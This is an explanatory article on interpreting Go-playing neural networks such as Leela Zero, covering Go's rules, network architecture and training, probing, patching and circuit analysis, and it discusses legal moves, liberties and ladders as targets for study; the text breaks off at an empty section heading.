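# Algorithmic tasks inside Go networks: legal moves, liberties, ladders and territory as targets for interpretability

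## The rules of Go, the networks that play it and the tools for looking inside them

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, each trying to end up with more of the board. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and programs that learn from games against themselves soon became much stronger than AlphaGo. All of these programs rely on neural networks, which learn to judge positions through training rather than from rules written by engineers. That judgement is stored in millions of numerical weights, and for the most part nobody can yet explain how the weights produce it.

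*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Go networks are convenient subjects because good play rests on many small problems with exact answers, such as whether a move is legal, how many empty points a chain of stones touches, and who owns a corner. Each of these is an *algorithmic task*, a narrow behaviour whose correct answer a short program can compute. The program can label as many test positions as a researcher wants, so tests can clearly refute a claim about how the network solves the task.

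### The rules

John Tromp and Bill Taylor state the rules of Go in ten lines in *The game of Go*. The board starts empty, and Black moves first. On each turn a player either passes or puts a stone on an empty point, and the stone stays there unless the opponent captures it. The diagram shows a 9×9 board, which beginners often use, with X for a black stone, O for a white one and a dot for an empty point.

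```
    a b c d e f g h i
 9  . X . X O . . . .
 8  X X X X O . . . .
 7  O O O O . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . . .
 5  . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . . . . . X O .
 3  . . . . . X O . O
 2  X X . . . . X O .
 1  O . X . . . . . .
```

Stones of one colour next to each other along the lines form a *chain*. Diagonal contact does not count, so in the lower left corner a2 and b2 form one black chain and c1 is another. The empty points next to a chain are its *liberties*. The chain at a2 and b2 has four, at a3, b3, c2 and b1. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and takes its stones off the board. The white stone at a1 has one liberty left, b1, and players call that state *atari*. Black can capture the stone by playing at b1.

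A *group* is one or more chains that live or die together, whether or not they are solidly connected. Writers on Go use these terms inconsistently. Landman (1996), in *Eyespace Values in Go*, calls chains "units" and lists six other names for them, including "group".

If White plays at b1 instead, the new stone joins a1 in a chain of two, which has no liberties and captures nothing. This is *self-capture*, or suicide. In each turn, a player first places the stone, then removes any enemy chains without liberties, and only then checks the liberties of the new stone's own chain. As Landman notes, every capture empties at least one neighbouring point, so a capturing move can never be suicide.

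Whether a move is legal can depend on the rule set, because rule sets differ on self-capture. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* lists it as forbidden under Japanese, Korean, Chinese and American rules and allowed under Ing and New Zealand rules. The Tromp–Taylor rules also allow it, but according to University of Alberta course notes, most Go programs use those rules with self-capture forbidden. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, an open-source program whose training games randomly varied whether self-capture was legal.

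The position on the right of the diagram is a *ko*. Black can play at h3 and capture the white stone at g3. The new black stone then has one liberty, g3. If White could retake it at once, the board would return to its previous position and the players could repeat the captures forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so White has to play somewhere else first. *Superko* is a stricter version that forbids recreating any earlier position. The British Go Association distinguishes a positional form, which compares only the stones, from a situational form, which also compares whose turn it is. Japanese rules have only the basic ko rule, so a longer cycle can leave the game without a result.

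Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, superko makes single-stone suicide illegal. If White plays a single stone at a9, in the upper left corner, the stone has no liberties and comes off immediately. The board is then the same as before the move, which counts as a repetition. Self-capture of two or more stones changes the board and is normally legal. Tromp and Taylor remark that once a rule set allows suicide, only superko can make a play on an empty point illegal.

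The same corner shows why some stones are safe for good. White has surrounded a black chain and filled all its outside liberties. The two remaining liberties, a9 and c9, are both *eyes*, empty spaces that the group encloses. White would have to fill both to capture the chain, but the first stone played in either is illegal or immediately removed, so Black is safe even if White gets any number of moves in a row. If the chain had only one eye, White could capture it by playing there, because that stone would fill the last liberty.

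A group made of several chains can enclose two single-point eyes and still die. Landman's sufficient condition for life is that each chain touches at least two of the eyes. If a chain touches only one, the opponent may be able to capture that chain and break the eye, which players then call a *false eye*. Players usually spot false eyes by checking the diagonal points around them. Landman points out that this local test is sometimes wrong, because if the group's stones form a loop that contains the eye, the group can live with two eyes that both look false. Such positions are very rare in actual games, but they show that looking at a small patch of the board is not always enough to tell whether a group is alive.

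The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under *area scoring*, a player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths through empty points reach only her colour. If both players passed in the diagram, Black would score 14 points (12 stones plus a9 and c9) and White would score 12 (11 stones plus h3). The empty points in the middle of the board connect to both colours, so they count for neither player. White also receives *komi*, a fixed bonus for moving second, often 7.5 points, which would make White the winner here.

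At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are doomed and remove them instead of playing out the captures. Many also use territory scoring, which counts surrounded points and prisoners and usually gives a margin within one point of the area-scoring result. Self-play programs tend to apply the rules literally, so a doomed stone still on the board at the end scores for its owner.

### What is inside Leela Zero

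*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, whose design underlies most modern Go networks. AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone, with no records of human games, and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind, which built it, did not release the weights, but anyone can download the weights of Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation. According to Leela Zero's documentation, repeating the original training would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware, so the project spread the games over volunteers' computers.

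Leela Zero's network receives a position as 18 *input planes*, each a 19×19 array of zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent. Of the last two, one is all ones when Black is to move and the other is all ones when White is. Silver and colleagues explain that a network needs the earlier positions because ko makes the legal moves depend on them, and needs the colour because komi makes the winner depend on which player is White.

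AlphaGo Zero had only one colour plane, all ones on Black's turn and all zeros on White's. A convolution treats the space beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so the edge is visible in this plane only when the plane is filled with ones. The network therefore had slightly better information about the edge on Black's turns. Leela Zero's extra plane removes this imbalance.

Nearly all the computation after that consists of 3×3 convolutions. A convolution computes a new number for every point of the board from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. It does so many times in parallel, and each resulting 19×19 array is a *channel*. In the largest Leela Zero network a first convolution turns the 18 planes into 256 channels, and 40 *residual blocks* follow. Each block applies two convolutions and adds the outcome to its own input. If $x_l$ stands for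 all the channels going into block $l$, and $f_l$ for the work of its two convolutions, then

$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_l + f_l(x_l)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. One of these convolutions has 256 × 256 × 9 weights, or about 590,000. Eighty of them come to 47 million, which is nearly the whole network.

Each convolution can carry information one point in any direction, including diagonally, so each block can carry it two points. This matters for any task that depends on distant stones, because a stone on the left edge cannot affect what the network computes at the right edge before the ninth block.

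Two small output stages, or heads, take the last block's output channels as input. The *policy head* reduces the 256 channels to two with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels but not points. Another layer turns the resulting 722 numbers into 362 scores called logits, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The softmax function, $p_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$, converts the logits $z$ into probabilities. The *value head* reduces the 256 channels to one, sends that through a hidden layer of 256 units and outputs a number between −1 and +1, where +1 means a certain win for the player to move.

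Nobody built a list of chains, a liberty counter or a test for legal moves into the network. If it has any of these, it learned them in training.

### How search and self-play train it

During a game the network works inside a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a procedure that explores possible continuations one at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of continuations explored so far. At each step it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

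$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$P(a)$ is the probability that the policy head assigns to move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions it has led to. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high policy probability early. As a move's count grows, the second term shrinks and the search's choice depends more on $Q(a)$. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once and the search adds the value to the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. The search then turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which are usually much better than the policy head's own.

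Training consists of the program playing itself. Every position from these games yields an example with two targets: the search probabilities $\pi$ and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the value head's output and the last term, whose $c$ is a separate constant, keeps the weights small. The next round of games uses the new weights, and so on. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 4.9 million games over about three days, and later for 29 million games over 40 days with a larger network.

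So the policy head learns to imitate the search, approximating in one pass an answer that the search needed many network evaluations to find. The approximation is imperfect. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about three games in four, the network from the 40-day run rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Interpretability studies usually examine the network alone, so an error they find may never show up in the full program's moves.

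Two features of this training matter when looking for algorithms inside the network. First, the exact rules of the game are in the search code, which considers only legal moves, and they influence the network only through the training targets. Second, the loss is averaged over positions that came up in self-play, so a rule of thumb that fails only in very rare positions barely increases it. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to find a method that is correct everywhere.

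### Probes, the logit lens and patching

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three easily confused questions: whether a network encodes a property, whether a particular component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm produces the behaviour from the input. Evidence about the first question is not enough to answer the other two.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activations to test whether the network encodes a property. To find out whether Leela Zero represents atari, a researcher could run it on thousands of positions, record the 256 channel values at each stone after block 5, and fit a linear formula that predicts whether the stone's chain has exactly one liberty. A short program provides the correct labels. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain the information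 in a form that is easy to read. The probe might be computing part of the answer itself, so a careful experimenter also trains one on a network with random weights and compares the results. Even a good result doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but they urge caution about what its presence implies.

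The *logit lens* needs no extra classifier. It feeds activations from the middle of the network straight into the output head, skipping the remaining blocks. In Go, this gives a provisional probability for each move. Haoxing Du, whose 2023 study of Leela Zero is the starting point for most of the tasks discussed here, did this after every block. On her two example boards, the eventual best moves already stood out by layer 10, amid a good deal of noise, but the output resembled the final policy only after layer 30. She also averaged the mismatch between the intermediate output and the final policy over 50 boards from real games, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

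It is a little surprising that the lens works, since training doesn't require the middle layers to represent information in a form the policy head can use. It probably works because each residual block adds to what is already there, so information about a point tends to stay at that point and in the same channel. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a paper on a chess network, notes that the Go work with the lens was limited to divergence measures. These track how close a provisional answer is to the final one but don't explain how the network gets from one to the other.

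*Activation patching* tests for causes. It starts from a *minimal pair*, two positions that differ in one detail which changes the correct answer. Take two boards that are identical except for a single white stone, which on the second board leaves a black chain in atari. The researcher runs the network on both and then runs it on the first board again, this time overwriting one channel with the values it had on the second. If the probability of the escaping move rises towards its level on the second board, the channel carries at least part of the difference. With $L$ for the log probability of that move, the effect of the patch is

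$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{first}}}{L_{\text{second}} - L_{\text{first}}}.$$

Zero means the patch changed nothing, and one means it reproduced the whole difference between the boards. Du reported her results on this scale as percentages. The technique came to Go from language models. Jenner and colleagues used it on chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), and they trace it to work by Vig and colleagues from 2020 and to two papers from 2021 and 2022.

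A patched channel affects every later block that uses it, so the measured effect combines many routes through the network. *Path patching* changes the signal along one route and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a researcher can send block 3's output from the atari board directly to the policy head while blocks 4 to 40 still receive the original version. If the escaping move gains nothing from this but gains a lot from an ordinary patch at block 3, the early signal affects the move only after later blocks have processed it.

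The method needs a network in which each block adds its output to its input, but Leela Zero applies a ReLU after that addition. Du therefore rewrote each block as $x_{l+1} = x_l + \tilde f_l(x_l)$, with $\tilde f_l(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + f_l(x)) - x$. The network still computes the same function, but one can now follow separate routes through it, because information can go either through a block or past it. Three blocks give eight routes, and forty give about a trillion.

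Researchers ultimately want to find the *circuit*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* defines as the minimal part of the network's computation responsible for a given task. In Leela Zero, finding the circuit means choosing among 10,240 combinations of block and channel. To recover the algorithm, researchers must also work out what each part computes.

### Where the list of tasks comes from

Du did her study during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She based her approach on work by Wang and colleagues on the language model GPT-2. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives an apple to someone not yet named, GPT-2 tends to predict "John" as the next word. Wang and colleagues studied only that behaviour and found the circuit that produces it. Playing Go well, like writing fluently, involves many considerations at once, so Du looked for a similarly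 narrow behaviour to isolate.

She settled on ladders. A *ladder* is a zigzag chase across the board in which every attacking move gives atari, and a *ladder breaker* is a stone in its path that lets the chased side escape. She built pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without, and used patching to find which parts of Leela Zero respond to the difference.

An appendix to the study proposed three more tasks for other researchers to investigate. The first was identifying legal moves, where the difficult cases are ko and self-capture. The second was escaping atari by playing at a chain's last liberty, which seems to require finding the whole chain, whatever its shape, and counting its liberties. The third was counting territory, since the value head's output just before the game ends should depend on who has more of the board. Du had not tested Leela Zero on self-capture or territory.

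Du preferred Go to chess because she guessed that it would force a network to generalise. A chess position with a pawn on d4 is very different from one with the pawn on e4, and even crude tables that give each piece a fixed value on each square work reasonably well, so a chess network might do well by memorising. Go has one kind of piece and a larger board, and a chain can take almost any shape anywhere on it, so Du thought a good network would need a general method for counting liberties.

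The guess is reasonable but may prove wrong. Convolution gives a network part of this generality automatically, because the same weights apply at every point and a pattern learned in one place works in another. It doesn't help in this way with chains of unfamiliar size or shape. A network could cover the common shapes with many separate rules of thumb and get the unusual ones wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites a finding of this kind about arithmetic, which networks can do with collections of heuristics even though a general algorithm exists.

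The reason for choosing Leela Zero over KataGo was more practical. KataGo is the stronger program, and Wu estimates that it learned at least ten times as efficiently as the Leela Zero project. But KataGo's inputs include liberty counts, ko restrictions and the outcome of ladders, which ordinary code computes beforehand, so the network doesn't need to compute them itself. Leela Zero receives only stones and colours. Du left open whether the two networks are similar inside.

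## The subtasks a Go network must solve, and what makes one a good target

The tasks in Du's study are some of the small problems that come up in almost every game of Go. The table lists nine of these problems, with a correct method for each, the greatest distance between the relevant points, and what information three networks are given. "Input" means that ordinary code computes the answer and supplies it to the network. AlphaGo refers to the 2016 version and KataGo to the 2020 version.

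| Task | Correct method | How far apart the relevant points can lie | AlphaGo | KataGo | Leela Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied points | Look for a stone of either colour | Same point | Input | Input | Input |
| Self-capture | Place the stone, remove captured chains, check the new chain's liberties | Length of the chains involved | Input | Must compute | Must compute |
| Ko | Compare the new board with the previous one (for superko, with all earlier ones) | Neighbouring points (for superko, the whole board) | Input | Input | Must compute from the last eight positions |
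| Atari | Check whether the chain has exactly one liberty | Length of the chain | Input | Input | Must compute |
| Liberty count | Trace the chain and count each neighbouring empty point once | Length of the chain | Input, up to 8 | Input, up to 3 | Must compute |
| Eyes | Find the spaces a group encloses and check which chains touch them | Extent of the group | Partly input | Partly input | Must compute |
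| Ladders | Play out the forced moves | Whole board | Input | Input | Must compute |
| Territory | Trace each empty region and see which colours it touches | Extent of the region | Must compute | Partly input | Must compute |
| When to pass | Pass if no move improves the final score | Whole board | No output for passing | Must compute | Must compute |

One of AlphaGo's input planes marked every legal move that didn't fill one of the player's own eyes. It left out occupied points, self-capture and moves forbidden by ko without indicating which reason applied. AlphaGo's policy network scored only points on the board, and its training data left out passes, so other code had to decide when to pass.

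KataGo's inputs are more selective. Wu lists 18 planes, plus ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. One plane marks moves that ko or superko forbids. No plane marks self-capture, but one of the ten numbers indicates whether the rules allow it, and three planes mark stones whose chain has one, two or three liberties. With those counts, the network needs only the four points around a move to check for self-capture. For eyes and territory, two planes mark areas that a version of Benson's algorithm can prove would stay safe even if their owner passed on every turn. The network has to work out the status of all less settled areas itself.

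### A record of what people thought was hard

Programmers supplied these inputs because they expected a network to learn slowly or badly without them. Of AlphaGo's 48 planes, 32 concern liberties and captures, two concern ladders and one concerns legal moves. The other 13 contain only the stones' positions, how long ago each stone was played, and constants.

DeepMind also trained networks on shorter lists of inputs and measured how often they predicted the move that a strong human player had made. A network given only the stones and a constant plane was right 47.6% of the time. Adding the age of each stone raised this to 54.7%, adding liberty counts left it at 54.7%, and the full list raised it to 55.4%. When the networks played their preferred moves without any search, the three reduced versions won 25%, 30% and 38% of their games against the full one, in that order. Liberty counts therefore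 helped the network win games even though they didn't improve its predictions. One explanation is that miscounting a chain's liberties rarely changes the network's preferred move, but loses the game when it does.

In a similar test, Wu trained a version of KataGo for about two days without the game-specific inputs and without two small rules that speed up the end of a game. It ended up 161 Elo points weaker than the full version, which had reached the weaker version's strength with only about two thirds of the training. A network can evidently do without the extra inputs, but it takes longer to become strong.

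In *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Barratt and Pan (2019) changed their network's architecture to handle ladders instead of giving it ladder results as inputs. The inputs did include legal moves and liberty counts. They added convolutions 39 points wide whose weights were zero except along the two diagonals, so that a single convolution could cover a ladder's whole path from any point on the board. The network predicted 47% of professional moves, but Barratt and Pan give no separate result for ladders, so it isn't clear whether the diagonal convolutions helped with them.

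AlphaGo Zero dropped all of this, including the ban on filling one's own eyes, which Silver and colleagues describe as standard in every earlier program. After 19 hours of training, its games showed the basics of life and death and territory. It learned ladders only much later, which surprised Silver and colleagues because ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. This delay seems to support the older programmers' view of ladders.

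### How far information can travel

The size and number of a network's convolutions limit what it can compute, whatever its training. Because a 3×3 convolution carries information one point in any direction, the natural measure of distance is the number of moves a chess king would need,

$$d = \max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|),$$

which is never more than 18 on a full-size board. In Leela Zero the first convolution gives one step and each block gives two more, so the reach after block $k$ is $2k+1$ points. The centre of the board can receive information from every other point after block 4. After block 40 the total is 81 steps, so distance across the board isn't the difficulty.

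AlphaGo's policy network began with a 5×5 convolution, which carries information two points, followed by eleven 3×3 convolutions, which carry it one point each. The score of a move therefore couldn't depend on a stone more than 13 points away. But a ladder that starts near one corner can depend on a stone near the opposite corner, about 15 points away. In such cases, the ladder input planes gave the network information it could not have computed with any weights.

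The same sum for KataGo's 20-block network gives 42 steps. KataGo also has a shortcut called *global pooling*. Two or three of its blocks compute the mean and maximum of some channels over the whole board and feed the results back to every point. In Wu's two-day runs, a version without pooling needed 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength as the full network. The pooled values don't include location, so they can show that some chain on the board is in atari, but not which one.

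Whether a distant empty point is a liberty of a given stone's chain depends on all the stones in between, so a network needs more than a view of the whole board to count liberties. The obvious method is for each convolution to pass information from each stone to its neighbours in the same chain. After $n$ convolutions, every stone has information from up to about $n$ stones away along the chain. On the 9×9 board below, Black's 49 stones form a single chain.

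```
    a b c d e f g h i
 9  X X X X X X X X X
 8  . . . . . . . . X
 7  X X X X X X X . X
 6  X . . . . . X . X
 5  X . X X X . X . X
 4  X . X . . . X . X
 3  X . X X X X X . X
 2  X . . . . . . . X
 1  X X X X X X X X X
```

The ends of the chain, at a9 and e5, are four points apart, so a signal can cross directly between them in four convolutions. A signal that follows the stones has to travel 48 links, or 40 steps if it moves diagonally at the eight corners. The same spiral on a 19×19 board has 199 stones, and the relay takes 180 steps even with the corners cut, which is more than twice the number of convolutions in Leela Zero. If the spiral's last two liberties were at opposite ends, the relay could not carry information about either liberty to the other end, and the chain would look as if it were in atari from both ends.

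Such a chain is very unlikely in a real game, but a network's relay may well fail long before 81 steps. A program would repeat one instruction in a loop, whereas each convolution has its own weights, so training has to find the relay step separately in every layer. There is little benefit to learning more steps than ordinary chains require.

The spiral rules out the relay, but other methods could still work. A network could work out which stones on the border of a small patch are connected inside it, then merge neighbouring patches into larger ones. Each merger takes roughly as many steps as the patches are wide, so the total number of steps depends on the width of the board rather than the length of the chain. This needs many channels to keep track of the connections, and it is unclear whether training would ever find it. Chain length could distinguish the two methods, because a relay should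 fail once a chain exceeds a certain length, even if it is coiled into a small area, while patch merging should be much less sensitive to length.

### Probing for patterns and for the words of commentators

A probe can succeed simply because the information was in the input. For example, a probe for atari would do well in KataGo's first layer, since the input has a plane for it.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) probed two Go networks in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. Its input planes sorted the stones by colour and number of liberties, with one more plane for ko. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger open-source program that learned through self-play and received only recent positions as input.

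Tomlin and colleagues collected 9,524 annotated games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments, from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. They produced two sets of labels. For the first, a program searched each board for four patterns: eyes, cuts, walls and ladders. For the second, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms and 60 ordinary control words each comment used. They trained a linear probe for every label on every layer and scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random example with the label above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

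| What the probe predicted | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board, average | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in the comment, average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "territory" | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The patterns were easiest to predict from early layers and the Go terms from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this to mean that the later layers encode abstractions like those in human commentary. The terms were also easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from one with random weights.

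The scores for single words are harder to interpret. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because both players know it is there, so the modest score for "atari" reflects reviewers' habits more than what the network has learned. One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko" in both networks, presumably because it tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position.

The pattern labels don't have this problem, but simple rules can pick out a wall or an eye from the raw board, so a high score in an early layer may mostly reflect the input rather than anything the network learned. Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns. The ladder label marks the last liberty of a chain in atari if playing there would leave the chain with exactly two liberties. A ladder can start or continue at that point, but the label doesn't record who would win it, which is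 the difficult part. Tomlin and colleagues call linear probing a correlational method and don't claim that either network uses the information the probes detected.

### Choosing a task to study

Unlike most of the 30 terms, the tasks in the table have exact labels. A few lines of code can detect atari without error, but nobody can write a program that reliably detects *aji*, the possibilities left in a position.

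The next requirement is that a small change to the board should change the answer, so that researchers can build minimal pairs. Two boards that differ only in the white stone that gives atari may also differ in the balance of territory. A third board, with that stone on a harmless point nearby, helps to separate the two effects. Generated boards also tend to look unlike real games, so a network might fail on them because they are unfamiliar and not because the task is hard. Repeating the test on positions from actual play can help to check for this.

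A subtask's answer also has to affect what the network does. The difference between one liberty and two often decides the best move, but the difference between eight and nine rarely does, so tracking it would help a network little. Territory and passing affect the output directly, but their exact answers are simple to compute only when the game is nearly over.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2, suggests that a good target is also one the network sometimes gets wrong. The study uses the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues, partly because the answer is a single word and easy to score, but also because GPT-2 gets some sentences right (79.7%) and others wrong. Errors are useful because an explanation of how the network works should also explain where it fails. Atari does well on this criterion and the earlier ones. Occupied points make a poor target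 by this criterion because Leela Zero's input planes encode the answer almost directly, and there may be no errors to explain.

### What a finished explanation has to show

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study that Du followed, is still a good guide to what such an explanation involves. Three steps are enough to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary": find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left.

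GPT-2 small has 144 *attention heads*, components that copy information from one word's position to another's. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out these steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this to steer a third group away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, looking at each stage for heads that affected those already found.

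They then tested whether the circuit was sufficient. Let $F$ be the average gap between the model's logits for the right name and the wrong one. The whole model scores 3.56. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps the rest. The circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.46, so it reproduced 87% of the effect. For atari, $F$ could be the gap between the log probabilities of the escaping move on the two boards of a minimal pair. The replacement averages could come from boards with the same chain and a random number of liberties.

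It is harder to show that the parts are necessary. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, had taught the model to keep backups. Someone who disabled one part at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Wang and colleagues therefore required that the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

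$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. A simpler circuit without the backup heads shows why this matters. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, but the gap became large when they removed the copying heads from both.

Checking every subset is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million. The full circuit did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect. They also checked for heads that contributed nothing, and found that each head made a difference of at least 1% of the model's score when they removed it together with a suitable set of others. So the best-known circuit of this kind has no obviously useless parts, but it probably lacks some that matter. The same checks would be much harder in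 Leela Zero, which has far more parts.

A list of parts can pass these tests even if we're still unsure what the algorithm is. Correctly predicting new cases is better evidence that we understand it. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example, and the share of sentences where the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when the trick works.

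An explanation should also state which inputs it covers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits that an automatic method had found on one version of the name task and tested them on other versions. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so the method was partly responsible for the poor results. A claim about atari in Leela Zero would need a similar check on chains of different lengths, both straight and bent, in the corner and in the centre.

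Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and refute. A claim about a Go task can meet that standard. Suppose a researcher claims that Leela Zero counts liberties with a relay that runs from block 3 to block 12. Those ten blocks contain 20 convolutions, so the network should start to miss a chain's second liberty when it is more than about 20 stones away along the chain. It should also overcount liberties on chains that form a ring, where a relay can return to its starting point and count the same liberties again.

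## Identifying legal moves: occupied points, self-capture and ko

A player may put a stone on any empty point unless the move is self-capture or recreates an earlier position. Leela Zero's network never receives this rule. Its policy head scores all 361 points on every turn, including occupied ones, and before training it spreads probability over them roughly at random. Du notes that after training, nearly all of the probability falls on legal moves.

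### How search teaches legality

The network learns from the search which moves are legal. Ordinary code discards illegal moves before the search can try them, so they get no visits and their training target $\pi$ is zero. Rosemarin (2018), in *Learning to favor legal moves*, asked on the mailing list of Leela Chess Zero, a sister project for chess, whether such a network gets better at finding legal moves or only at ranking the moves left after the program removes the illegal ones. Alexander Lyashuk, a developer, replied that training gives illegal moves a target probability of zero, so the network has to learn legality too.

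The policy part of the loss shows how strong this pressure is. Let $m$ be the total probability that the network puts on illegal moves, and let $q_a = p_a/(1-m)$ be its probabilities for the legal moves after rescaling them to add up to one. Because $\pi$ is zero on every illegal move,

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a = -\log(1-m) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log q_a.$$

The first term is the loss from putting probability on illegal moves, and the second depends only on how the network ranks the legal ones. With 200 stones on the board, an untrained network that gives all 362 outputs equal probability puts 55% of it on occupied points, which makes the first term 0.80. Once the network has cut that share to 1%, the term is 0.01, and cutting it further barely lowers the loss.

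An illegal move therefore adds noticeably to the network's loss only if the network would otherwise give it substantial probability. A forbidden ko recapture is often the move a player would most like to make, and giving it 40% would add 0.51 to the loss in that position. A pointless stone inside an opponent's eye would get almost no probability even if the rules allowed it, so learning that it is illegal would barely reduce the loss. Training is therefore likely to produce a good test for ko and perhaps no separate test for hopeless self-captures.

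All this applies only if the training code includes the illegal moves' scores in the softmax. If the code removed them first, $m$ would always be zero, and training would not directly teach the network legality. Anyone studying legality in another network should first check how its training code handles these scores.

In Leela Zero, a small mistake about legality does no harm during play because the search discards illegal moves everywhere in its tree. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero use the rules to work out the position after each move they consider. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, instead uses a learned network that takes an internal state and a move and produces the next internal state. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root of the tree, which is the actual position in the game.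 Deeper in the tree, it can try a stone on an occupied point. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

The paper also gives some indirect evidence that this works in Go. MuZero still played well with searches up to 100 times longer than those it trained with, which would be surprising if the search often reached impossible positions. But an occasional illegal move deep in the tree might do little damage, so the result doesn't show that MuZero's network learned the rules exactly.

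### The exact test

Where the rules forbid self-capture, and leaving ko aside, a player can play on an empty point if at least one of the following is true:

- the point has an empty neighbour;
- it touches one of the player's own chains that has at least two liberties;
- it touches an enemy chain in atari.

In the first case, the new stone has a liberty of its own. In the second, the move uses up one of the chain's liberties and another remains. In the third, the point must be the enemy chain's last liberty, so the move captures that chain and gives the new stone a liberty. If none of these is true, the new stone's chain has no liberties and the move captures nothing.

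The test doesn't need a full count of liberties. It only has to establish whether each chain touching the point has a liberty anywhere else. Suppose earlier layers have produced one channel for empty points, one for the player's own stones that are not in atari, and one for enemy stones that are. For an empty point, let $e$, $s$ and $c$ be the number of its four neighbours marked in each of these channels. Then

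$$\text{illegal} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - e - s - c)$$

is one if the move is self-capture and zero if it is legal. A single 3×3 convolution followed by a ReLU can compute this everywhere on the board. The difficult part is detecting atari, which for a long chain depends on distant stones and is the core of the liberty-counting task.

Most moves can be identified as legal without examining the surrounding chains. On the 9×9 board that illustrated the rules, 54 of the 58 empty points have an empty neighbour, so either player may play there. Only a9, c9, b1 and h3 require a look at the surrounding chains. Black can play at all four. White can play at h3, because one of the white stones next to it has other liberties, but would be making a self-capture at the other three. A network that only checked for occupied points and empty neighbours would therefore classify nearly every point correctly, so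 a high average score on legality is little evidence that a network can judge the other points correctly. A useful test set has to consist mainly of points with no empty neighbour.

### A distant stone that changes the answer

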